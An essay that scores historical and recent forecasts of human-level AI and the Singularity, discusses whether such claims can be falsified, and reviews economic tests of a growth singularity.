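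## How dated predictions have turned out

Researchers have been predicting dates for human-level machines since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online collection, quotes a 1958 prediction by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating AI "within a generation". In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec was confident that exponential growth in computing would lead to humanlike abilities by around 2010. We can't tell from a collection of failures how often such forecasts fail, but these came from some of the best-informed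 people in the field.

### Deadlines for human-level and superhuman machines

Good was more cautious. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his wording could mean a probability only slightly above 50%, so a single miss is weak evidence against his judgement.

Vinge made his prediction in two versions. In the abstract of his 1993 paper, he wrote that people would have "the technological means" to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In the main text, he expected them to have created it by then. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The main-text version failed in 2023. The abstract's version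 is harder to judge, because if someone builds a superintelligence in 2028 with methods that companies knew in 2023, one could argue that the means existed on time.

Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, and he repeated both dates in a 2024 sequel to his book. He wrote that by 2045, the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. There is no agreed scale for intelligence, so people may still disagree after 2045 about whether he was right.

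The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) that describes month by month how AI might automate coding and then reach superintelligence during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year can still be unlikely, as when someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less.

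| Forecast | Claim | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | A computer is world chess champion | 1968 | 29 years late |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any human work | 1985 | missed |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine exists (more likely than not) | 2000 | missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI is largely solved | about 1997 | missed |
| Kurzweil, 1980s | A computer beats the world chess champion | 1998 | correct (1997) |
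| Moravec, 1988 | Computers have humanlike abilities | about 2010 | missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence exists | 2023 | missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | The same, as his outer limit | 2030 | open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level AI | 2029 | open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity | 2045 | open |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | Superintelligence (most likely year) | 2027 | open, progress slower than in the scenario |

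Five predictions of a general human-level or superhuman machine have passed their deadlines, and all five were wrong. They were made 20 to 35 years ahead. Most of the remaining deadlines, including those of forecasts made in 1993, 1999 and 2025, fall between 2027 and 2030.

### How closely events have followed AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario contains many smaller predictions that have already come due. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted. By July 2026 they had raised the figure to about 75%.

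The scenario predicted that AI systems would score 85% on a software-engineering test by the middle of 2025, up from 72%, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, about four months later than predicted.

The total also depends on how one combines the results. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. For time horizons, progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the forecasters' model, but only 66% of the pace in their published curve, which contained an error. The forecasters graded their own work, though they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet.

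Even at 65% of the pace, the jump to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought about a year later was more realistic, because they expected spending on computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly. An error of a year or two would be much smaller than Simon's, but forecasting two years ahead is also much easier than forecasting twenty.

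### Scoring Kurzweil's smaller predictions

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains predictions for 2009 on subjects ranging from portable computers to the economy. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 of them and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. His often repeated score of 86% comes from this count.

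Volunteers were much harsher when they rated Kurzweil's predictions on a five-step scale for *Assessing Kurzweil: The Results* (Armstrong, 2013), a post on LessWrong. They rated about 30% as clearly true, about a third as false, and the rest somewhere in between. The New Atlantis reports that Alex Knapp of *Forbes* also found most of the predictions for 2009 wrong. One was that advances in computing would bring continued economic expansion, but 2009 was a year of deep recession.

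Much of the gap comes from how generously people read the wording. Kurzweil predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard. He scored this as true because he counted music players, cameras and phones as computers, but a reader of Armstrong's post objected that people still bought more notebooks than tablets. Kurzweil also predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted iPods pinned to blouses and phones in pockets as examples. Because the book gave its predictions by decade, he treated those that were only a few years from coming true as "essentially correct".

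The scorers also disagreed about what counts as one prediction. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier self-assessment in which Kurzweil found 108 predictions in the same book and rated 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, which is 94% instead of 86%. One of Armstrong's volunteers had to mark the statement that drivers would use intelligent roads for long-distance travel, which was false, separately from the statement that local roads would still be mostly conventional, which was true. A failed prediction about roads therefore earned half marks.

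Several readers pointed out that an accuracy percentage means little unless one knows how hard the predictions were. Luu, in *futurist predictions*, credits the economist Bryan Caplan with 100% accuracy, achieved mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's bad ones. Many of Kurzweil's predictions also depend on one another. Someone who correctly expects chips to improve can make separate predictions about laptops, phones and supercomputers and be right about all of them.

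Kurzweil fairly complained that one critic had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and ignored the other 139. Some volunteers may also have marked predictions false because they hadn't heard of products that already existed. A better test would compare him with other people who judged the same statements in 1999. One reader remembered judging them in the margins of the book while in high school, and hoped to find the copy.

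I think 86% is far too generous, but 30% could still be a good score for specific claims made ten years ahead. His errors also follow a pattern. About a decade after his 2010 assessment, a reader who went through his predictions for 2019 commented that he had missed badly on hardware, for instance by expecting carbon-nanotube chips. He had done much better on software such as speech recognition and machine translation, though some of it had worked well for only a few years.

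### What sceptics said AI would not do

Sceptics have left a shorter record because few of them attach dates to their doubts. Those who disbelieved Simon in 1965 were right, but hardly any of them recorded a date of their own. Sceptics' checkable claims have often been wrong too. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997.

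The worst recent miss was in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. An OpenAI model solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

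| Forecast | What AI would not do | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter, 1979 | Beat everyone at chess without general intelligence | none | wrong (1997) |
| Mitchell Kapor, 2002 | Pass a strict Turing test (a $20,000 bet against Kurzweil) | 2029 | open |
| Median of surveyed researchers, 2024 | Solve a problem like the Millennium problems | about 2054 | wrong (2026) |
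| Marcus | Make the progress in mathematics that Schmidt predicted | none | wrong |
| Moll and Imas, 2026 | Raise economic growth above 10% a year | 2036–2041 | open |

Sceptics did better on the consequences of AI. Most of the forecasters Todd compares expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there have been none. Lambert (2026) notes in *Where I stand on RSI* that the main risks people warned about in the safety debates of 2023 and 2024 did not arrive on the forecast dates.

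### Eighteen months of forecasts, group by group

Todd compared different groups' forecasts with what happened over about 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. When they said something would happen in six months, six to eighteen months would have been a good forecast.

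He also scored himself. His forecasts for the first two rows below were higher than most people's.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, by end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
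| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, by end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The forecasts were furthest off on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, and much closer on revenue and use at work. Like Kurzweil's, these forecasts are also far from independent of one another. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and anyone who expected the old pace to return would have forecast too low on nearly every question. Todd says this was his main mistake, since in early 2025 he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

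His other mistake was to think in percentage points. A score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, so the comparable rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. Scores rise this way early in an S-curve, so straight-line forecasts will be too low until the curve starts to flatten.

Most forecasts underestimated AI progress, but some overestimated it. Respondents to a forecasting survey expected a score of 88% on the software-engineering test by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%. AI 2027 also overestimated progress on this test. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for expecting time horizons of eight hours by August 2025. Instead, he found that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jump.

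### Experts change their dates

The AI 2027 forecasters pushed their dates back after publishing the scenario, then brought them forward. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers was late 2029. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved it to the middle of 2028. One reason was that time horizons were growing faster than they had thought. Another was that Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, decided that a horizon of one year, rather than three, would be enough for such an AI. At a steady doubling time of four months, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved the dates only slightly.

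Then METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now inferred from METR's report. The revision shows that they were willing to change their minds, but the earlier low estimate is a reason to be wary of the model, which they adjusted to fit METR's result and used again.

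The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind even more. He says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He was impressed by how quickly AI had gone from failing school mathematics to solving famous problems. He thinks solving well-defined problems will be even more valuable in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want new concepts as well as answers, while AI companies mainly want to know which training method works best.

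Other forecasters gave a wide range of odds:

- Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, sees a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports the estimate.
- Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.
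- The researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.
- Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first endorsed METR's findings but grew less comfortable with that position, and thinks people are updating too quickly.

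These revisions are not independent pieces of evidence. Several forecasters were responding to the same METR report, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, helped Patel with his essay. Mowshowitz finds it odd that people needed METR's report, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months.

Whether the explosion happens before 2029 will also be only modest evidence about whose judgement to trust. Suppose Kokotajlo gives it a 60% probability and Erdil gives it 20%. Kokotajlo will have given the outcome three times the probability Erdil did if it happens, and Erdil will have given it twice the probability Kokotajlo did (80% against 40%) if it doesn't. Erdil's smaller predictions may be more useful because they can be checked sooner. He expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry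 at roughly human speed.

### Dates, speed and explosions

The speed of progress (k in the growth equation) and the chance of an explosion (which depends on r) are separate questions. If r is 1 and k is 7 a year, capability grows about 1,100-fold every year, far faster than almost every forecast, but the percentage rate never rises. If r is 1.5 and k is only 0.07, growth looks slow for decades, then capability goes to infinity after about 29 years. Todd's comparison is mostly evidence about k. AI may reach a benchmark score three years early because of larger budgets, a new training method or AI systems that improve their successors, and only the last is the loop that Good described.

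The November revisions combine the two questions, which *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates. Davidson considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. If AI caused the faster pace, he argues, better AI must add more research labour than he had believed. If it did not, the same research effort must produce more progress than he had believed, unless hiring or the computing power for experiments also sped up. Either would strengthen the loop, but a shortage of computing power could weaken it later, so in his view the evidence "could still go either way".

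Tadepalli adds that even a fully automated AI laboratory might not lead to superintelligence. People who expect a long delay usually think AI will lack data from fields outside AI research, and METR's study of Anthropic did not examine that.

A missed date is similarly indirect evidence. Good's argument that machines could design better machines doesn't depend on a date, so it could be right even though his twentieth-century prediction was wrong. Dividing k by ten makes the explosion take ten times as long to arrive, but it still happens. However, a miss does count against the reasoning that produced the date. Moravec predicted humanlike abilities by 2010 based on the growth of computing power. Computing power grew much as he expected, but the abilities did not appear, which is good evidence that computing power was not enough by itself.

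Repeated misses are also evidence that the event may never happen. Suppose that in 1993 someone gave superhuman AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2023, a 20% chance of arriving later and a 20% chance of never arriving. Once 2023 had passed without it, the chance of "never" would have risen from 20% to 50%, because the two remaining possibilities were equally likely. Progress since then could lower that figure, but only to the extent that it is evidence of superhuman ability in general, not only in mathematics and programming.

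## Whether the claim could be shown false

A forecast that a Singularity will happen some day can't be proved wrong the way a forecast for a particular year can, because the event can always come later. Many critics see this as the clearest sign that the idea isn't scientific.

### Popper's criterion

Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that a scientific claim has to rule out something people could observe. "All swans are white" passes this test because it rules out black swans. "There is a black swan somewhere" fails because, however many white swans people find, a black one could be somewhere they haven't looked. "A Singularity will happen some day" fails in the same way because, however many years pass without one, it could still happen later.

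A claim that can't be shown false may still be true. No failed search could have disproved the claim that black swans exist, and Dutch sailors found some in Australia in 1697. But if no observation can count against a claim, its supporters can't cite the lack of contrary evidence in its favour.

A forecast with a deadline such as "by 2030" can be shown false if the forecaster also says what has to happen by then. Kurzweil's forecast of a Singularity in 2045 has a date, but there is no agreed way to tell whether it has come true. A journalist could check the forecast "By the end of 2030, at least one leading AI company will leave all its research to AI", which gives both a date and a threshold.

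Most forecasters give probabilities, which a single outcome can't strictly refute. If an event given a 70% chance doesn't happen, that is unremarkable. If ten independent events, each given a 70% chance, all fail to happen, either the forecaster's figures are wrong or a roughly one-in-170,000 event has occurred.

### Changing a theory after a miss

When a predicted date passes without a Singularity, supporters can keep the theory and choose a new date. The philosopher Imre Lakatos pointed out that scientists often protect their theories in a similar way, and are sometimes right to. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 they found Neptune within a degree of that position. They later tried the same explanation for an oddity in Mercury's orbit,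 but found no such planet.

Lakatos judged a research programme by its changes. He called it progressive if the changes predict new facts and some of these predictions come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures.

Moving a forecast of superintelligence from 2027 to 2028 predicts nothing new if the only reason is that 2027 is nearly over. The revision is more useful if the forecaster's model also predicts how long AI systems' time horizons should be by next summer. Believers in rapid progress have had some successes of this kind. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) cites a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of performing well enough for gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI system did so in July 2025. He also says a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, covering the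 years to 2026, has held up surprisingly well. These successes make the programme look progressive on what AI can do, but they are weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, which is a separate prediction.

### What would count against each claim

The four claims called the Singularity need different tests.

| Claim | Observation that would count against it | When anyone could make it |
|---|---|---|
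| Technical change is accelerating | A series chosen in advance, such as computing power per dollar, grows more slowly for ten years despite high spending | within about ten years |
| Prediction fails beyond some point | Forecasts written before superhuman AI arrives prove as accurate afterwards as forecasts usually are | only after it arrives |
| Machines that design machines set off an intelligence explosion | AI does nearly all AI research for several years, and progress is no faster than before | once AI does the research |
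| The result is a superintelligence | AI stays close to the best humans for years, despite growing resources, in many fields where better work is clearly possible | once AI reaches that level |

The words "chosen in advance" matter most for the first claim, because a supporter who chooses the measure afterwards can pick one that is still speeding up.

The second claim is the hardest to test because nobody can check it before superhuman AI exists. But a single correct, nontrivial forecast would disprove its strongest form, that nothing at all will be predictable.

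Good's claim about an explosion is conditional, so the absence of an explosion is only weak evidence against it while people still do much of the research. If machines took over and progress didn't speed up, a supporter could reply that the machines weren't yet good enough. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as machines doing the research.

The fourth claim can be tested only in fields where human performance can be improved on, because a tie between people and machines may mean that both have reached the limit of what is possible. AI has already solved mathematical problems that had defeated the best mathematicians, so the dispute is now about whether machines will surpass people at nearly all intellectual work rather than just some of it.

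### Denials without a date

The claim "There will never be a Singularity" is falsifiable in Popper's sense, because a Singularity would refute it. But only the event itself could refute it, so the test is useless to anyone who wants a warning. "Not any time soon" is not falsifiable, and neither is "machines will never really think" unless the speaker says what a machine would have to do to count as thinking.

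*Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, an essay from September 2026, states that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not able to create superintelligent AI". This claim is about the present, so it would not be refuted if they created one a year later. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which is easier to refute. Moll and Imas's forecast about economic growth has a threshold and a deadline.

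Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, also made predictions that could be shown false. He put the final ceiling on computer power below 10^25 calculations per second, where Kurzweil expected 10^50 and beyond, so a single computer above that ceiling would prove him wrong. He also predicted that evolutionary milestones would start to appear less often before 2045, but testing this would require people to agree on what counts as a milestone.

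Another objection is that the forecast has no basis. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, quotes the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, who calls the claim that AI is likely to become smarter than people by 2030 "completely baseless". She argues that nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would have to carry out to build a machine smarter than us. If people knew, they would have built one already. Popper similarly argued against predicting history because nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow.

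Häggström replies that this argument is too broad, because it would apply to every technology before its invention. People can have good reason to expect a problem to be solved without knowing the solution. For example, the planners of the Human Genome Project expected sequencing to become much faster before anyone had built the machines that sped it up. Hattiangadi could still be right that the evidence for 2030 is weak, but that wouldn't make the forecast unfalsifiable, since it can easily be checked in 2030.

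### Looking for a Singularity in the economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017, final version 2021), the economist William Nordhaus tries to turn the idea into a set of measurements. He defines a Singularity as arriving when economic growth passes 20% a year, a rate at which the economy doubles in less than four years.

In his model, labour and "information capital", such as computers and software, produce everything. Growth then follows this rule:

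growth of output = α × (growth of capital's productivity + growth of the capital stock) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

Here α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. In a competitive economy it equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. If labour is constant and the two capital terms add up to 15% a year, output grows by 6% a year when α is 0.4 and by 12% when α is 0.8. Faster growth also leaves more to invest, so the capital stock grows faster.

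Whether α rises depends on how easily capital can replace labour, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, businesses switch to the rapidly improving input, and capital's share approaches 100%. If it is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck, and better computers eventually stop mattering to the economy. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that became 10% more productive each year, growth passed 200% a year, the top of Nordhaus's chart, after about 70 years. Wages also rose extremely fast, although workers' share of income fell almost to zero.

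Output in this Singularity is finite on every date, so despite the name it isn't a mathematical singularity. Once capital's share is close to 100%, the part of growth that comes from investment multiplies by about 2.7 every ten years in the simulation. If it starts at 5% a year, it reaches 14% after ten years, 37% after twenty and 100% after thirty. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) points out that Nordhaus doesn't distinguish growth that reaches infinity on some date from growth that never does. It also notes that today's exponential trends are fully consistent with its own model, in which growth does reach infinity.

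Nordhaus derived six tests and applied them to American data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* uses three of them and other indicators to compare recent figures with the pattern before 2020. The table shows its ratings from July 2026.

| Sign of an approaching Singularity | Data to about 2015 | Data to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | ambiguous: close to 1 | dropped: hard to measure |
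| Productivity grows faster and faster | no: growth peaked in the 1950s | neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | yes: about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | strong evidence |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | no: falling slowly | dropped: could go either way |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | yes, slowly | mild to strong evidence |
| Productivity surges outside information technology, where unmeasured gains would appear | no | dropped: no regular data |

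Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity was not near. In his simulation, growth passed 20% a year when capital's share reached 80%. He extended the two positive trends in a straight line and found that capital's share would reach 80% around 2100, and that information capital would take more than a century to reach the same level.

The last test in the table illustrates Lakatos's standard well. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, Kurzweil admitted in 2024 that productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s, when information technology should have raised it, and called this one of the "great economic mysteries" of the past decade. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, had suggested that the statistics were missing the gains. This defense makes a new prediction, because if computers were improving faster than the figures showed, the industries that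 use them should seem to get more productive for no visible reason. Nordhaus looked for that effect and didn't find it on any broad scale.

The Stanford researchers dropped the test that compares capital with output because they expect each unit of capital to produce more and more once capital drives growth. The ratio of capital to output would then fall. Nordhaus's own equations support this expectation, at least for capital that isn't adjusted for quality, so his negative result on that test is weak evidence.

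Of the twelve indicators in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker, six are neutral, four show mild evidence of transformation and two show strong evidence. The researchers see "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". An indicator counts as mild evidence if it is above 80% of the values that chance would produce had the trend stopped in 2010, and as strong evidence if it is above 95%. By chance alone, two or three of the twelve should be at least mild, and six are. But several of them overlap, and both of the strong ones, capital's share and the share of software and research in business assets, are rated strong because an old upward trend has continued. Small differences can also change a rating. An earlier version of the tracker rated real interest rates neutral, and the July version rates them mild with the same explanatory note.

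Other recent figures also show no dramatic change. Haver Analytics writes that many people expect AI to cut labour's share of American income, but "it hasn't happened yet" as of the first quarter of 2026. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) finds no strong evidence of a new era, though it says the mixed signals resemble those that preceded the productivity surge of the 1990s.

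These results are evidence against a Singularity that is already under way in the economy, but much weaker evidence against one that hasn't begun. A reader in a forum discussion, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, accepted the tests as evidence against an early date but objected that they rest on fairly little short-term data and a model with strong assumptions. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a different model, in which output goes to infinity in a finite time even if capital is initially a poor substitute for labour, because capital generates data, and data make capital better at more tasks. An elasticity below 1 today would therefore not rule out runaway growth later.

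Predictions of large effects soon can be tested faster. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy in 2030 under different assumptions. In the extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15% a year and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. That is a drop of nearly four percentage points a year, about eight times as fast as the trend Nordhaus found, so it should be obvious well before 2030. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. The scenarios aren't forecasts, but believers and sceptics can both compare actual growth and labour's share with them.

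### Why measurements cannot settle singular growth

Suppose economists and AI companies measured everything perfectly. They still couldn't tell whether growth was heading for infinity, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows. Ord writes the speed of growth as dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any rule that links capability to its own growth. The time needed to get from today's level, A₀, to infinity is then

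t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

Growth is singular if the total time taken by all the small gains, across every level of capability, is finite. But that total includes levels that no machine has reached, so existing measurements cover only part of it.

Two imaginary cases show how misleading the measured part of a growth curve can be. Both start at a capability of 1, with k at 0.7 a year. In the first, the growth exponent is 1.5 until capability reaches 100, after about two and a half years, and then drops to 1. Capability then grows about 1,100-fold every year but never reaches infinity. In the second, the exponent is 0.5 until capability reaches 100, after about 26 years, and then rises to 1.5. The percentage growth rate falls throughout those 26 years, but capability goes to infinity within another 29. Extrapolating from the data up to 100 would wrongly predict infinite capability in the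 first case and wrongly rule it out in the second.

Even a growth rate that keeps rising isn't proof of a singularity. In Ord's example, capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continues, capability grows super-exponentially but is still finite on every date.

Assuming that the exponent never changes would solve this problem, but if the exponent were close to 1, measurements of it would have to be very precise. Over a thousandfold rise in capability, an exponent of 1.01 raises the percentage growth rate by just 7% and an exponent of 0.99 lowers it by 7%, yet only the first leads to infinity. Reasonable analyses of Anthropic's recent acceleration gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, so nobody could detect such a small difference.

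Ord still counts measurements as limited evidence, for an explosion if the exponent is above 1 over some range and against it if the exponent is below 1. He also finds that choosing between a score and its logarithm as the measure of intelligence doesn't affect whether growth is singular, because if the score goes to infinity, so does its logarithm.

### What remains testable

Popper's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that growth will be singular, unless the claim's supporters commit to a particular curve. But Ord isn't sure that anyone working on these models believes capability will become infinite. The claims people care about concern finite changes, and these claims can be shown false.

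Generation times can be used to test the claim, since singular growth requires them to shrink towards zero. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report theirs, especially for pretraining and for the later stage of reinforcement learning. Suppose three successive generations take 12, 9 and 6.75 months. Each takes three-quarters as long as the last, so the next should take about five months. If it takes seven, the pattern has broken. Engineers can also look for a minimum generation time, set for example by the shortest time in which anyone could train a large model. A firm minimum would rule out singular growth, whatever the earlier trend.

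Claims that AI speeds up progress can also be tested. If AI makes progress ten times as fast, a company whose models used to gain 15 points a year on some index should gain 15 points in about five weeks. The total speed is easy to observe, but estimates of how much of it is due to AI depend on judgement, because nobody can rerun the same year without AI. A forecast about total speed is therefore a better test than one about its cause, although only evidence about the cause can show whether Good's loop is at work.

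### The comparison with religion

Many critics think tests like these are beside the point because people believe in the Singularity for reasons the tests don't address. The religion scholar Robert Geraci argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that forecasts such as Moravec's and Kurzweil's follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In both, a flawed world is about to give way to a perfect one, where the faithful will live on in better bodies. Eryk Salvaggio's *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025) compares attending a conference on the dangers of advanced AI to attending a church service for someone else's faith.

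Modis calls the work of Kurzweil and his followers "para-science". Readers can check the part of this charge that concerns method, which is that they don't define terms precisely, verify data or estimate uncertainties. For example, Kurzweil made a serious error in claiming fifteen independent sources for his graph of milestones, because one of them was Modis's own average of thirteen of the others. The rest of the charge is weaker. Modis calls Kurzweil and his followers believers more than scientists, and belittles Bill Gates, who endorsed Kurzweil's book, as a college dropout. He also admits that he stopped reading the book at about page 150.

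*Pareidolic and Uncomplex Technological Singularity* (2018) proposes that people see accelerating change because they expect it, much as they see faces in clouds. This is plausible for lists of milestones, because someone has to choose the events. It is less plausible for the price of computing, which kept falling after Kurzweil published his graph. New data are the best test of whether a pattern is imagined, because nobody could have selected them to fit it.

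Eden complains that such attacks treat the debate itself as illegitimate. Critics mock the "rapture of the nerds", and an American think tank called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites" for worrying about AI. Eden blames much of this on films, saying that critics attack the robot uprising of *Terminator* while serious authors reject that story and worry about machines that are indifferent to people. To make the two sides address each other's real arguments, he and his colleagues published a book in which a critic answered each essay. Eden is right that refuting a film doesn't refute Good's argument, but a claim must still rule out some possible outcome to be a scientific hypothesis.

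The main reply to the comparison is that a belief's resemblance to religion doesn't show that it is false. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had grown from a "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted the idea because it sounded like Genesis. Most astronomers accepted a hot beginning after two radio engineers detected its leftover radiation in the 1960s.

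The resemblance still has some value as evidence. If hope of escaping death would lead people to believe in the Singularity anyway, the number of believers is weak evidence that it will happen. The number of disbelievers is also weak evidence against it, since it is comforting to think that life will go on much as before. Neither motive affects a measured benchmark score or a checked proof.

### What responsible scepticism requires

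Williams says he is broadly sympathetic to scepticism but wants it to be "responsible". In his view, responsible sceptics accept that AI is improving rapidly. They don't call it fancy autocomplete, deny that it can do things it already does, or confidently predict that progress is about to stop. They also don't assume that human abilities depend on something mysterious that no machine could copy.

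Sceptics can still doubt what Williams calls the superintelligence perspective, which holds that AI will soon automate AI research, quickly become far more capable than people and then transform the world very fast. He thinks extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and this would be the largest and fastest change in history. But he knows of no decisive argument against it, so he thinks sceptics must accept that the believers might be right, and that this possibility should strongly influence collective decisions.

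Williams adds that the best sceptical arguments concern only speed and scale. They are reasons to expect slower self-improvement, more uneven superintelligence and more gradual effects than believers do, but not a different direction. He considers this concession hugely important, and for policy it may be. It is less useful as a test of the theory, because "AI will become much more capable and change the world" is nearly as hard to refute as "a Singularity will happen some day". Evidence could settle little between the two sides except speed and scale, so both would have to put numbers on these. For instance, a sceptic could predict that American economic growth will stay below 5% a year until 2035, and a believer could name the year in which it will reach that rate.
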